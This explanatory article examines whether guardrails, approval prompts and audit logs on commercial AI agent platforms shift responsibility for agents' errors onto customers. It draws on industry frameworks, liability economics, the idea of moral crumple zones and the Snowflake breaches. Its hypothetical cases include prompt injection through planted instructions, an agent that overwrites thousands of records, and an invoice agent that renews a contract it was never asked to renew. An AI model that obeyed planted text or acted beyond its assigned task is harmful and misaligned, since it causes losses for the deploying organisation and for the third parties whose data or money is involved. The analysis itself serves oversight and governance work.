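# Guardrails and Audit Features in Commercial AI Agent Platforms: Do They Shift Responsibility onto Customers?

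## Agent platforms, their safeguards, and three meanings of responsibility

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions through other software, such as sending messages, changing files or making payments. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on text that produces text in reply. An agent platform is a commercial product on which organisations run agents or build their own. The companies that sell these platforms (the vendors) supply safeguards: limits on what an agent may do, requests for a person's approval, automated checks, and records of activity. Their contracts leave the organisation that buys the platform (the customer) responsible for most of what its agents do.

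People disagree about whether the safeguards help customers meet that responsibility or shift it onto customers who cannot meet it. Defenders see a fair division of labour, in which the vendor builds the controls and the customer, who alone knows what the agent is for, sets them and answers for the result. Critics reply that customers are left to prevent harm, and take the blame when prevention fails, without being able to see enough of the system to do that work.

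There is no settled definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists the usual features as some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps towards a user's goal. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an agent more mechanically, as a language model combined with ordinary, non-AI components that call and run external tools. This definition suits questions of responsibility better because it includes the ordinary components, which carry out the action and can also stop it.

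A hypothetical online retailer subscribes to an agent platform and builds a customer-service agent with three tools: one to read orders, one to issue refunds, and one to change records in the order database. An employee in the service department gives the agent its instructions. The platform vendor rents the agent's model from another company rather than training its own.

### How one action happens

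A shopper complains that a kettle arrived broken, and the employee types an instruction to refund it. The platform sends the model this instruction, along with descriptions of the three tools and the inputs each requires. The model cannot operate the order system directly. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, the model only emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back to the model.

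The model first outputs a request for the order-reading tool, with an order number. The platform's code looks up the order and returns the price. The model then outputs a request for the refund tool, with the order number and an amount of £35. The code passes this to the payment system, and the money leaves the retailer's account. The code reports success, the model writes a sentence for the employee, and the loop ends.

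Whoever runs the code between a model's tool request and the tool's effect can in practice stop the action. That may be the customer or the platform provider. With Anthropic, some tools run in the customer's own application, while others, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers. For the server-run tools, the customer's application usually receives the record of a call after the call has finished.

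A guardrail, in the broad sense, is a technical limit or check on what an agent may do, supplied with the platform. This includes automatic checks, human approval and access controls, which determine what an agent can reach. Some vendors use the word more narrowly. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* uses it only for automatic checks and treats human approval as a separate control, while IMDA also treats access controls as separate. In Foundry, Microsoft's service for building agents, automatic checks can run at four points: the user's input, the proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output. A separate Microsoft specification lists eight, adding the agent's start and shutdown and the moments before and after each call to the model. At any of the eight, a policy can allow the action, warn, deny it or escalate it.

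The table follows the kettle refund through the four basic points.

| Point in the action | What happens at the retailer | What a guardrail can do | What a log entry can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | The employee asks for a refund | Block requests outside the agent's job | Who asked, when, and in what words |
| Tool call | The model requests a £35 refund | Refuse amounts over a limit, or pause for approval | The tool, its inputs, the rule applied and any person's answer |
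| Tool response | The payment system reports back | Screen the returned text for planted instructions | The result, including errors |
| Final output | The employee reads that the refund has gone | Remove card details from the reply | The reply as sent |

The check on tool responses guards against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. A shopper could, for example, put them in an order's delivery notes. But the retailer can set the firmest guardrail before any of the four points, by not giving the agent the database tool. IMDA recommends this kind of limit over written instructions telling the agent not to use a tool.

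What a check catches depends on where it is placed. In OpenAI's toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, output checks run only for the agent that writes the final answer, and tool checks run only on the tools a developer has attached them to. If the retailer later splits its agent in two and keeps its refund limit in the input check, that check will not examine refunds requested by the second agent.

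A confirmation prompt is a request that a person approve or refuse an action before the agent takes it. OpenAI illustrates this with a support agent that can cancel orders. The developer marks the cancellation tool as needing approval. When the model requests the tool, the run stops, saves its state and reports an interruption, then resumes once the application supplies a decision. That decision need not come from a person. OpenAI's sample code prints the tool's name and then approves the cancellation automatically, which is fine for a demonstration, but a real customer has to replace the automatic approval with a person or a considered rule. IMDA gives deleting a database and making payments above a set amount as examples of steps that call for human approval, and the retailer's agent has tools for something close to both.

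These controls are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent ran, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let users write rules for the agent. It is less clear how much control these features give people. Michael and Roesner tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and concluded that frequent prompts could create an "appearance" of control while the products reduced actual control, for instance by approving some actions without notifying the user. All five were finished products, so the finding does not automatically apply to an agent that a retailer has configured for itself.

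An audit log is a stored record of what an agent did, when, and on whose authority. People use it afterwards to repair damage or settle who did what; it does not stop actions as they happen. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), says an agent's log should contain its identity and session, every tool call with its inputs, messages between agents, human overrides, and attempts to cross a boundary. CoSAI also recommends recording the model's written reasoning where it is available, although IMDA cautions that such reasoning may not faithfully explain the agent's actions.

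### Coding tools, office assistants and building platforms

Products differ in how many of these safeguards the customer has to set up. Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files and run commands for programmers, who can often judge a proposed command on sight. Office assistants work with mail, documents and websites for people who may have no technical training. They come ready to use, and the vendor has already chosen most of the checks. ChatGPT's agent, for example, asks for approval before it completes a purchase.

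Platforms for building agents, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, leave far more to the customer, who chooses the tools, the guardrails and the events that start the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, 13 of them business platforms of roughly this type. Consumer products tended to have built-in guardrails, while agent-building platforms generally offered them as optional modules. Seven of the 13 described ways to set up guardrails but no sandbox, a sealed environment that contains the damage if an agent goes wrong. Once deployed, many such agents start work when an email arrives or a database record changes, with nobody watching. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and did not test the products, so a guardrail that a vendor never described would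 count as missing.

A safeguard in one of a vendor's products may not carry over to its others either. Codex has an automated review, in which a second model judges actions in place of a person, but OpenAI warns developers that applications built with its agent toolkit do not inherit it. Similarly, Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* describes a ready-made component that runs the whole loop of requests and results, but directs developers who want human approval or custom logging to write the loop themselves.

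CoSAI divides the work between vendor and customer in the same way. With a finished application, the vendor designs the safety systems and the customer handles configuration and business rules. On a general platform for building AI applications, the application's safety systems are the customer's job. The retailer is in that position, regardless of its experience in designing such systems.

### The parties

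Five parties have a stake in the kettle refund. The model developer trained the model, and the vendor sells the platform. The retailer is the customer, and its service employee is the user, meaning the person who instructs or supervises the agent. The shopper is an outsider who had no say in the agent's design but may suffer from its mistakes.

Legal and policy writing uses other names for these parties, and uses them inconsistently. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act distinguishes providers of models, providers of systems and "deployers", who use a system under their own authority. The retailer would be a deployer in that sense. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use "deployer" only for a company in the middle of the chain that adapts a model for a particular use, and call the organisation at the end of the chain the "user".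 A deployer's duties can therefore be the vendor's in one document and the retailer's in another.

One company may also fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT's agent, builds the product and hosts the virtual computer on which the agent works. The invented retailer has two roles, since it built the agent it uses. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, shares the roles with other companies. Its Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models, HubSpot supplies the platform, and its business customers fill in the templates that shape each agent. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product in which neither HubSpot nor its customer fully controls or sees what the other contributed.

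Knowledge is divided along the same chain. Reed and colleagues note that the developer knows how its model tends to fail but not where people will use it, while the organisation at the end of the chain knows the use but may not know about the failures. Some risks arise only when the parts are combined, so no party could have found them by examining its own part. Both sides of the dispute can use this division of knowledge. Only the retailer knows that its database tool can reach every open order, which is a reason to make the retailer set the limits. But the retailer cannot know how often the model misreads an instruction to change a single record, and a sensible limit depends on that too.

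### Three meanings of responsibility

Suppose the employee asks the agent to correct one shopper's address, and the agent overwrites the address on 2,000 open orders. Parcels go to strangers, with the buyers' names and purchases inside. The question "Who is responsible?" has three possible meanings here, and their answers can differ.

Responsibility may mean the task of preventing harm. The vendor could have shipped the platform with a block on bulk changes. The retailer could have withheld the database tool or capped the number of records it could alter, and the employee could have refused the action if a prompt had shown its scale. Responsibility may also mean a contractual duty to bear a loss. The retailer must pay to resend the goods, and its contract with the vendor determines whether it can recover any of that money. Finally, responsibility may mean legal liability to an injured person.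 The shopper whose purchases were revealed to a stranger signed nothing with the vendor, and an agreement between the vendor and the retailer does not by itself cancel any legal claim the shopper has.

CoSAI's framework separates these meanings by giving every activity exactly one accountable party and leaving liability and the other consequences of failure to contracts, regulation and governance policy. A vendor can therefore cite such a framework to show who should do the work, but not to settle who is liable if it fails. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) compares the terms of nine providers of AI coding tools and finds that they consistently leave users responsible for whether the output is correct and lawful. Liability can also arise outside contract, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats negligence, defective products and an employer's liability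 for those who act on its behalf separately from contract. These rules still apply to new technology, and DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement by four British regulators, sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

A safeguard can shift one kind of responsibility and leave the others unchanged. If the vendor adds a confirmation prompt before every database change, the retailer's employee takes on part of the task of preventing errors. The contract still allocates the cost of the lost parcels as before, and the employee's approval does not weaken the shopper's claim against the retailer. Conversely, a vendor might promise to reimburse the retailer for certain legal claims, which would shift some of the cost to the vendor without making another bulk overwrite less likely.

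The three kinds of responsibility affect one another, mostly through evidence. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for a failed machine depends on what someone could have foreseen and what precautions they took. A log entry showing that the employee approved the change at 14:02 bears on both points. The vendor can cite it as proof that its safeguard worked and that the retailer's staff let the change through. If the log also kept the prompt, and the prompt mentioned an address update but not the number of orders affected, the retailer can cite the same entry to show that its employee had no fair chance to catch the error.

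## The case that vendor safeguards divide the work fairly

Defenders of the present arrangement start from what each party knows. The customer chooses the agent's task, the data it can read and the permissions it holds, and many of the risks depend on those choices. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for customers' heads of security, states the conclusion: the person or organisation that deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome".

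The guide's most persuasive example is a hypothetical invoice agent. The agent detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The company allows payments to this supplier, and the amount is within the limit, so every technical check passes. But renewal commits the company to a contract, and the company had only asked the agent to process invoices. A vendor writing general-purpose checks could not have known whether this company would let an invoice agent renew a contract.

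Google Cloud tells users of its agent platform much the same: "You're the expert in the security and regulatory requirements for your business." The customer also influences how much damage a failure can do. The potential damage grows with the permissions a user has granted, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. An instruction hidden in an email does little harm if the agent has limited tools and an isolated workspace, but it could leak a company's data if the agent can open every file and use stored passwords.

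The vendor's part is to supply the means of control. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) is a typical announcement. AgentCore, Amazon's agent platform, already let customers set which actions an agent may take. The update also lets them screen the inputs to each tool call and the outputs of each action for prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data. Few retailers could build that themselves. Without such controls, a company's options are poor. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, addressed to customers' security chiefs, warns that flatly refusing to allow agents leads employees to connect them in secret, with no records and usually no off switch. It proposes aiming for risk that is "legible and bounded", so that the company can decide what to accept.

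### The model from cloud computing

This way of dividing the work comes from cloud computing, where companies rent computing power and storage from a provider. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* begins with a company that runs all its own hardware and software and is therefore "100 percent responsible" for security. When the company moves to the cloud, the provider takes on some of that work.

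AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides security work between Amazon and the customer. Amazon is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run the services, while the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning its own data and settings. The division depends on the product. A customer that rents a virtual server must update the operating system and configure the firewall. A customer that rents file storage leaves the operating system to Amazon, but still decides who may open the files and chooses among the encryption options. Each side patches its own software and trains its own staff. Amazon says the arrangement reduces the customer's burden and gives it flexibility and control.

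AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* applies the same formula to agents, prepositions included.

A company that moved its servers to the cloud handed over work it had been doing. Whether an agent platform also saves the customer work depends on what the customer would have done without it. If the retailer would otherwise have built its refund agent from scratch, the platform saves it effort. But if its clerks used to issue refunds by hand, the platform brings new work, such as deciding what the agent may access and watching for planted instructions. Defenders can fairly answer that the retailer adopted the agent for the savings, and that this work comes with using it.

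### Two industry frameworks

Cloud providers divided responsibility between two parties. CoSAI extends the idea to the longer chain behind an agent, which it splits into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. In its main example, an attacker uses prompt injection to get past the guardrails of a customer-facing chatbot connected to a database, and the chatbot reveals personal information. CoSAI traces the failure through four parties. The last column of the table applies CoSAI's analysis to the retailer, which built its agent on a vendor's platform.

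| Party | What it answers for | Who that is for the retailer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's susceptibility to prompt injection, and documentation of known weaknesses | The company that rents its model to the vendor |
| Platform provider | Isolation that limits how far the damage spreads | The vendor |
| Application developer | Guardrails, input checks and limits on data access | The retailer |
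| Deploying organisation | Classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may read, and planning for incidents | The retailer |

The practical advantage of this scheme is that each layer has an owner, so people can start repairs before they settle who is at fault. Otherwise, according to CoSAI, the model provider tends to blame the configuration, the cloud provider points to the customer, and the application team cites the model's limitations. Still, the retailer fills two of the four rows, and one of them contains the controls that CoSAI thinks should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data.

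On a managed platform, however, CoSAI makes the agent vendor accountable for the prompts that govern planning and tool calls, and the customer for its own instructions. It also grades agents from level 0, which only provide information, to level 5, which make decisions across several domains without supervision. At the lowest levels, the user or the customer is accountable for each action. At the middle levels, accountability moves to the application developer. At the top two levels, the agent vendor shares it with that developer, and at level 5 customers should ask for contract clauses that say so. This sharing is hard to reconcile with CoSAI's principle that each activity has exactly one accountable party. The shift away from the user also partly supports the critics, because it is hard to hold people accountable for actions they no longer choose.

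In its summary of the framework, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) uses an AI purchasing agent at a financial firm to illustrate the split. The vendor is responsible for the engine that coordinates the agent's steps, the application developer for the limits on what the agent can agree to, and the firm for the business rules and for deciding when a person must step in. Contributors to the framework included Cisco, ServiceNow, Meta, Anthropic and IBM. Several of them sell AI products, so the framework is better evidence of what vendors will accept than of what a neutral party would propose.

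The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, divides the work in more detail. Its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five roles: cloud service provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider (roughly, the platform vendor), application provider and AI customer. The retailer would again hold two roles, application provider and AI customer. The current version, described in Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026), sets out 247 control objectives (statements of what a safeguard should achieve) in 18 domains and lists who owns each objective. It comes with separate instructions for each role and a 320-item questionnaire that a customer can use to assess a supplier.

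The matrix covers AI services in general. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) adapted it to agents, which may keep memories between sessions, hand work to other agents and use tools that belong to other organisations. It maps the ownership of controls onto ten layers of an agent's architecture and introduces an "Agent Owner" with "ultimate, non-delegable accountability" for everything the agent does, including work it passes on. The retailer would probably be the Agent Owner. It would then have to answer for the 2,000 overwritten addresses even if a weakness in the model caused the error, and raise the model's share of the fault with the vendor afterwards. Under CoSAI's approach, responsibility would depend on which layer failed. The two approaches can coexist, because one party can answer for an agent's actions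 as a whole while others answer for the parts, but they give the retailer quite different starting positions in a dispute.

### How Anthropic divides the work

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from April 2026, describes the division of work from a vendor's perspective. It separates an agent into the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment where the agent runs. A well-trained model can still do damage if the harness is badly configured or a tool allows too much.

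During training, Anthropic puts its model in ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing to ask instead of assuming. In the company's data on real use, the model checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while user interruptions rise only slightly. If that holds generally, the vendor already handles, through training, part of the supervision that people might expect from the user. Anthropic also trains the model to recognise planted instructions, monitors live traffic for attacks and has outside testers try to break its defences.

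The user decides which tools to switch on and whether each kind of action is always allowed, needs approval or is blocked. For example, a user might let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. For long tasks in Claude Code, a user can instead approve a whole plan at the start, an option Anthropic introduced because people sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. Anthropic also asks customers to think carefully about the tools, data, permissions and environments they give an agent, because all the company's defences together "are not a guarantee".

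OpenAI's guide divides responsibility in a similar way for agents that run on a provider's platform. The provider secures the service, keeps customers separate from one another and protects any passwords it stores. The customer decides who may start an agent, what it may access, how much authority it has and when a person must approve.

Both companies thus accept substantial duties, but some risk remains even when vendor and customer have both done their work properly. OpenAI's guide leaves responsibility for the outcome with whoever deployed the agent and makes no exception for this remaining risk. Anthropic's post does not say who should bear it.

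### The cheapest preventer

The economics of law offers a way to test whether this division of work is fair. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them. It follows that a loss should generally fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to take the precaution. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) proposed that courts ask which party is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison.

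Suppose the retailer's vendor has 10,000 customers (all figures here are invented). The vendor could build a check that catches destructive commands, such as an instruction to wipe a database, for a one-time cost of $2 million. If each customer had to build its own for $5,000, together they would spend $50 million, which is $48 million more than the vendor would.

Giving the task to the wrong party can also mean nobody does it. Suppose one customer in 200 loses $100,000 to a destructive command each year, and the check would stop four in five of these losses. Across the platform, the losses come to $5 million a year and the check would save $4 million, so the vendor's version would pay for itself in six months. A single customer would spend $5,000 to avoid an expected loss of $400 a year, so most would sensibly go without the check.

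The right refund limit, by contrast, depends on the retailer's business. A kettle shop might stop automatic refunds at £100. That limit would block ordinary refunds at a jeweller's and allow nearly every refund at a greeting card shop. The vendor can provide the setting, but only the retailer can choose the figure. Some safeguards need work from both parties. To stop the bulk change of addresses, the vendor would build a feature that counts the affected records before a change goes through, and the retailer would decide how many is too many.

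The argument therefore supports the defenders' view on refund limits and similar business rules. It also implies that the vendor should be responsible for the check on destructive commands, and it provides no general reason for contracts to make customers bear losses that such a check would have prevented.

Defenders can reply with a point associated with the economist Ronald Coase. If bargaining costs little, the parties can reach the efficient result whichever of them the law makes bear the loss. The vendor could build the $2 million check and charge each customer $200 for it. Customers would pay because the check saves each of them $400 a year on average, and the contract could still make them bear any remaining losses. But customers have little reason to pay unless they can tell a good check from a bad one. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no rigorous, standardised way to compare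 agents' resistance to prompt injection, and that nobody independently verifies the companies' own tests.

*The Economics of Strict Liability*, which summarises work by the economist Mario Rizzo, raises a different objection. When technology is changing, courts lack the information to work out which party could have prevented the harm more cheaply. In practice, a judge would not have the $2 million figure, and a new model might halve it or make the check useless. Rizzo preferred to hold whoever caused the harm liable, however reasonably they had behaved. That rule is simpler, but it is harder to apply to agents than it sounds, because a bad refund has causes in both the vendor's model and the retailer's permissions.

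### Where the cloud comparison breaks down

A storage setting behaves predictably. If the retailer marks a folder of customer records as private, the service will consistently refuse strangers, and if the retailer leaves the folder public, it can fairly be blamed for the leak. A permission given to an agent determines much less of what happens. It allows the agent to issue refunds, but the vendor's model then chooses which ones. AWS itself draws this contrast in a post on its security framework for AI, calling traditional workloads "deterministic" and AI workloads "probabilistic, adaptive, and autonomous". It warns that the same prompt can produce a compliant response one time and a non-compliant one the next.

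A popular variant of the analogy has the same weakness. A 2025 article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, compares the model developer to a car manufacturer, the platform to a dealership and the customer to the driver, who must answer for an accident. But the retailer's employee is more like a passenger who names a destination than a driver who steers the car.

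The model can also change while the customer's settings stay the same. Anthropic notes that a single new model generation can meaningfully change what agents can do. Tools change too. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connector alter data, and advises customers to block new actions until someone has reviewed them. It adds that customers may not be able to see parts of the supporting infrastructure. A retailer that tested its agent carefully in March may be running a noticeably different one in June. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), a market analysis, concludes that the cloud model mapped responsibility by layer of technology, whereas agents need it mapped for each decision, from what the business wanted to who repairs the consequences.

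Defenders reply that the important limits should sit outside the model. AWS advises customers to enforce authorisation independently of it, so that they can change models without rebuilding their security. In its example, an attacker hides a request for credit card numbers in an ordinary-looking question, and the model acts on it. The separate policy system still blocks the request, because the agent has permission to read only the product catalogue. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends limits that no manipulation of the agent's context can override. If the retailer's payment system rejects any refund above £100 and stops after 50 a day, the agent can refund at most £5,000 a day, whichever model the vendor uses.

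This handles the worst case well and restores much of the predictability of a storage setting, but it does not prevent poor judgement within the limits. The invoice agent, for example, never exceeded its payment limit. OpenAI would have caught that renewal by defining the task more narrowly and requiring independent approval for new commitments. If a person gives that approval, the safeguard depends on how reliably people notice a bad request, and the Forum itself worries that prompts users click through create an "illusion of oversight". The Forum also says that narrower limits make the agent less useful.

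The defenders have a strong case against a retailer that set no refund limit and lost £50,000 on a single refund. Their case is much weaker when the agent issues 50 mistaken refunds of £30, all within a limit the retailer chose sensibly. That retailer did the part of the work that only it could do, and the errors came from a model it can neither inspect nor retrain.

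## The case that vendor safeguards move responsibility to the customer

Suppose the retailer's vendor responds to those mistaken £30 refunds by adding a confirmation prompt. Each refund waits for the service employee, who sees an order number, an amount and two buttons. The employee gets 200 of these a day while also answering the phone, and the screen does not show whether the agent has matched the complaint to the right order. Most refunds are correct, so the employee approves nearly all of them. When a wrong one goes through, the log shows that the employee approved it by name. Before the prompt, the retailer could at least say that none of its staff had seen the refund.

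Critics of the present arrangement think such cases are typical. Their argument has four steps:

1. A prompt or setting leaves a record that the customer could have prevented the harm.
2. The customer often lacks the time, information or skill to use it well.
3. The vendor knows this, and still decides what the prompt shows, how often it appears and which settings are on when the product arrives.
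4. The safeguard therefore moves blame to the customer further than it moves control.

The argument does not depend on bad faith, since a vendor may add an approval prompt sincerely and whoever clicked last may still be blamed. There is little dispute that audit logs produce a record, as they are designed to, or that companies point to human error after failures. Amazon, for example, attributed an outage involving its own coding agent to "user error". There is also little doubt that vendors know about the problem, since Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have both acknowledged that people may approve prompts without much attention. It is harder to show that customers cannot use the safeguards, and a high approval rate does not prove it, because most of the actions may be fine. It is also harder to show that blame is actually assigned according to the record.

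### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the pattern its best-known name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's two main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found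 systemic problems but also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not failed.

The other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the automatic system handed control to pilots who had spent much of their careers monitoring it. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to lower it. American headlines concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew these sensors could ice over and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

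Elish also notes that under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. Similarly, a confirmation prompt that appears on time has worked as designed, whether or not the employee could understand it.

In these case studies, operators took the public blame for failures that designers and managers helped cause. The studies cannot show how often this happens, and Elish gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits and press coverage targeted the manufacturer and its machine. The technicians could not know anything was wrong unless a patient reported pain. If that ignorance helped protect them, a prompt may take away an operator's best defence even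 when it conveys very little. Elish also limits her claim to public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, although she expects those perceptions to influence official reports and the law.

### Green's critique of human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee algorithms in government, such as the risk scores that judges consult when deciding whether to release a defendant. Some restrict fully automated decisions, and others require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm's advice. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight, but none of them defines the term.

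Green then compared these policies with research on how people behave. People defer to automated advice even after training and explicit instructions to check it. When they do overrule an algorithm, they tend to do so in the wrong cases. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations of the algorithm's output did not reliably help, and in some studies they increased people's trust in wrong answers. But staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did override many of its errors. The task is still awkward, because agencies adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

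That part of Green's case is based on many experiments and field studies. The claim that oversight also shifts blame is based on reasoning and a few examples. The most vivid is from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a plainly incorrect facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief. He disciplined the detective and said facial recognition had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors were more responsible because they had chosen to put such a system into use.

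In Detroit, the blame fell on the customer organisation's junior staff rather than on the organisation itself. The vendor and the retailer's managers might both find it convenient to blame the employee who approved the refund. "The customer" would then be two parties with opposed interests, the managers and the employee.

Green's evidence applies only partly to agents. An employee can check whether a refund matches an order, provided the prompt shows the order and there is time to read it, but a judge deciding a case has no way to verify a prediction that the defendant will offend again. People may therefore oversee simple agent actions better than predictions. Green accepts that better design could also help, for instance by asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. But Green also holds that even reliable oversight would weaken the accountability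 of those who chose the system. That argument is more persuasive for police surveillance, which critics consider unjust even when it is accurate, than for a refund agent whose every mistake an employee catches.

### Secure by design

The critics' proposal comes from cybersecurity. In October 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the guidance *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from a dozen other countries. Its first principle is that software makers should take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes. Vendors should judge themselves by whether their customers become safer, not only by how much they invest in protective features.

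CISA mainly criticises hardening guides, which list the settings a customer must change to make a product safe. Some guides are hard to find, and others assume expertise that readers lack. Millions of customers must each do the work, and smaller organisations lack the staff and money for it. A few vendors could do it once for everybody, and the same reasoning applies to the $2 million check on destructive commands. CISA therefore wants the important protections on from the start, at no extra charge, with repeated warnings to anyone who runs the product in an unsafe state, like a car's seat-belt chime.

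CISA also objects when some vendors explain a breach by saying that the customer had not enabled a particular feature. It argues that they should instead explain whether the feature would have prevented the breach, and consider making it the default. If a setting would have stopped the harm and the vendor shipped it switched off, the record in the critics' first step is evidence about the vendor's choice as well as the customer's.

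The guidance explicitly covers AI systems, but it is a policy position rather than a research finding. It does not measure how many breaches safer defaults would prevent, and it acknowledges that development may cost more and that small vendors may struggle. It says the burden should not fall "solely" on the customer, which leaves room for vendors and customers to share it. A safe default is also harder to identify for an agent than for a login page. For example, the safest setting for the retailer's refund tool is off, but that would make the refund agent useless.

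### The Snowflake thefts

The clearest precedent concerns Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other companies' data in the cloud. Starting in April 2024, criminals logged in to customers' accounts with stolen passwords and copied the data. The affected accounts lacked multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Snowflake and Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, notified about 165 customers that they might be exposed. Lawsuits allege that the criminals took personal information about more than 500 million people.

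Customers had made the break-ins to their Snowflake accounts easy. The passwords came mostly from malware on computers that Snowflake did not own, and some that had leaked as early as November 2020 still worked. TechTarget, citing analysis by Mandiant and Snowflake, reported that at least 79.7% of the accounts the criminals used had a history of exposed credentials. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2024) listed old passwords, missing firewall controls and missing multi-factor login on the hacked accounts, and said these failures "seemingly reflect gross negligence".

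But Snowflake had left multi-factor login off by default. Customers' administrators could not make it compulsory, so each user decided whether to enrol, as Cybersecurity Dive's *Snowflake-linked attacks are testing the cloud’s shared responsibility status quo* reported. Ofer Maor of the security company Mitiga said that most vendors of online business software let administrators enforce it. A customer's head of security could therefore be answerable for hundreds of logins without being able to require multi-factor login for them. The same person could, however, have had the old passwords changed.

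Snowflake consistently denied fault. It said it had found no evidence of a vulnerability, misconfiguration or breach of its platform (Snowflake, 2024), and SecurityWeek reported that Mandiant traced every case it handled to customers' credentials. The chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy, told investors that "the issue wasn't on the Snowflake side", CIO Dive reported. These accounts identify whose defences the criminals broke through, but they do not explain why a product holding so much sensitive data accepted a password alone.

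Outside specialists disagreed about the remedy. Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos argued that many organisations will choose badly if given a choice, so the vendor should remove the choice. Kaustubh Medhe of Cyble, another security company, warned that putting too much responsibility on vendors could make everyone else feel less responsible.

In July 2024, three months after the thefts began, Snowflake let administrators require multi-factor login and turned it on by default for new accounts, but left it optional for existing customers. Snowflake later announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025, then postponed the deadline. *Planejamento para a descontinuidade dos logins com senha de fator único*, Snowflake's planning page for customers, sets final enforcement for October 2026 and attributes the latest extension to customers' complaints about the complexity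 of the timetable. The speed of the July change suggests that Snowflake could have offered the switch before the thefts, although the complaints suggest that many customers would not have welcomed being required to use it.

Two Snowflake customers agreed to settle claims that they had negligently failed to protect people's information, Advance Auto Parts for $10 million and Neiman Marcus for $3.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025). Two months after approving those settlements, the court dismissed the same plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake at the joint request of both sides. One of the dismissals was the US District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs* (2025). AT&T's $177 million settlement is far larger, but it covers more than one incident,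 according to Law360's *AT&T Users' Attys Score $59M, $177M Data Breach Deal OK'd*.

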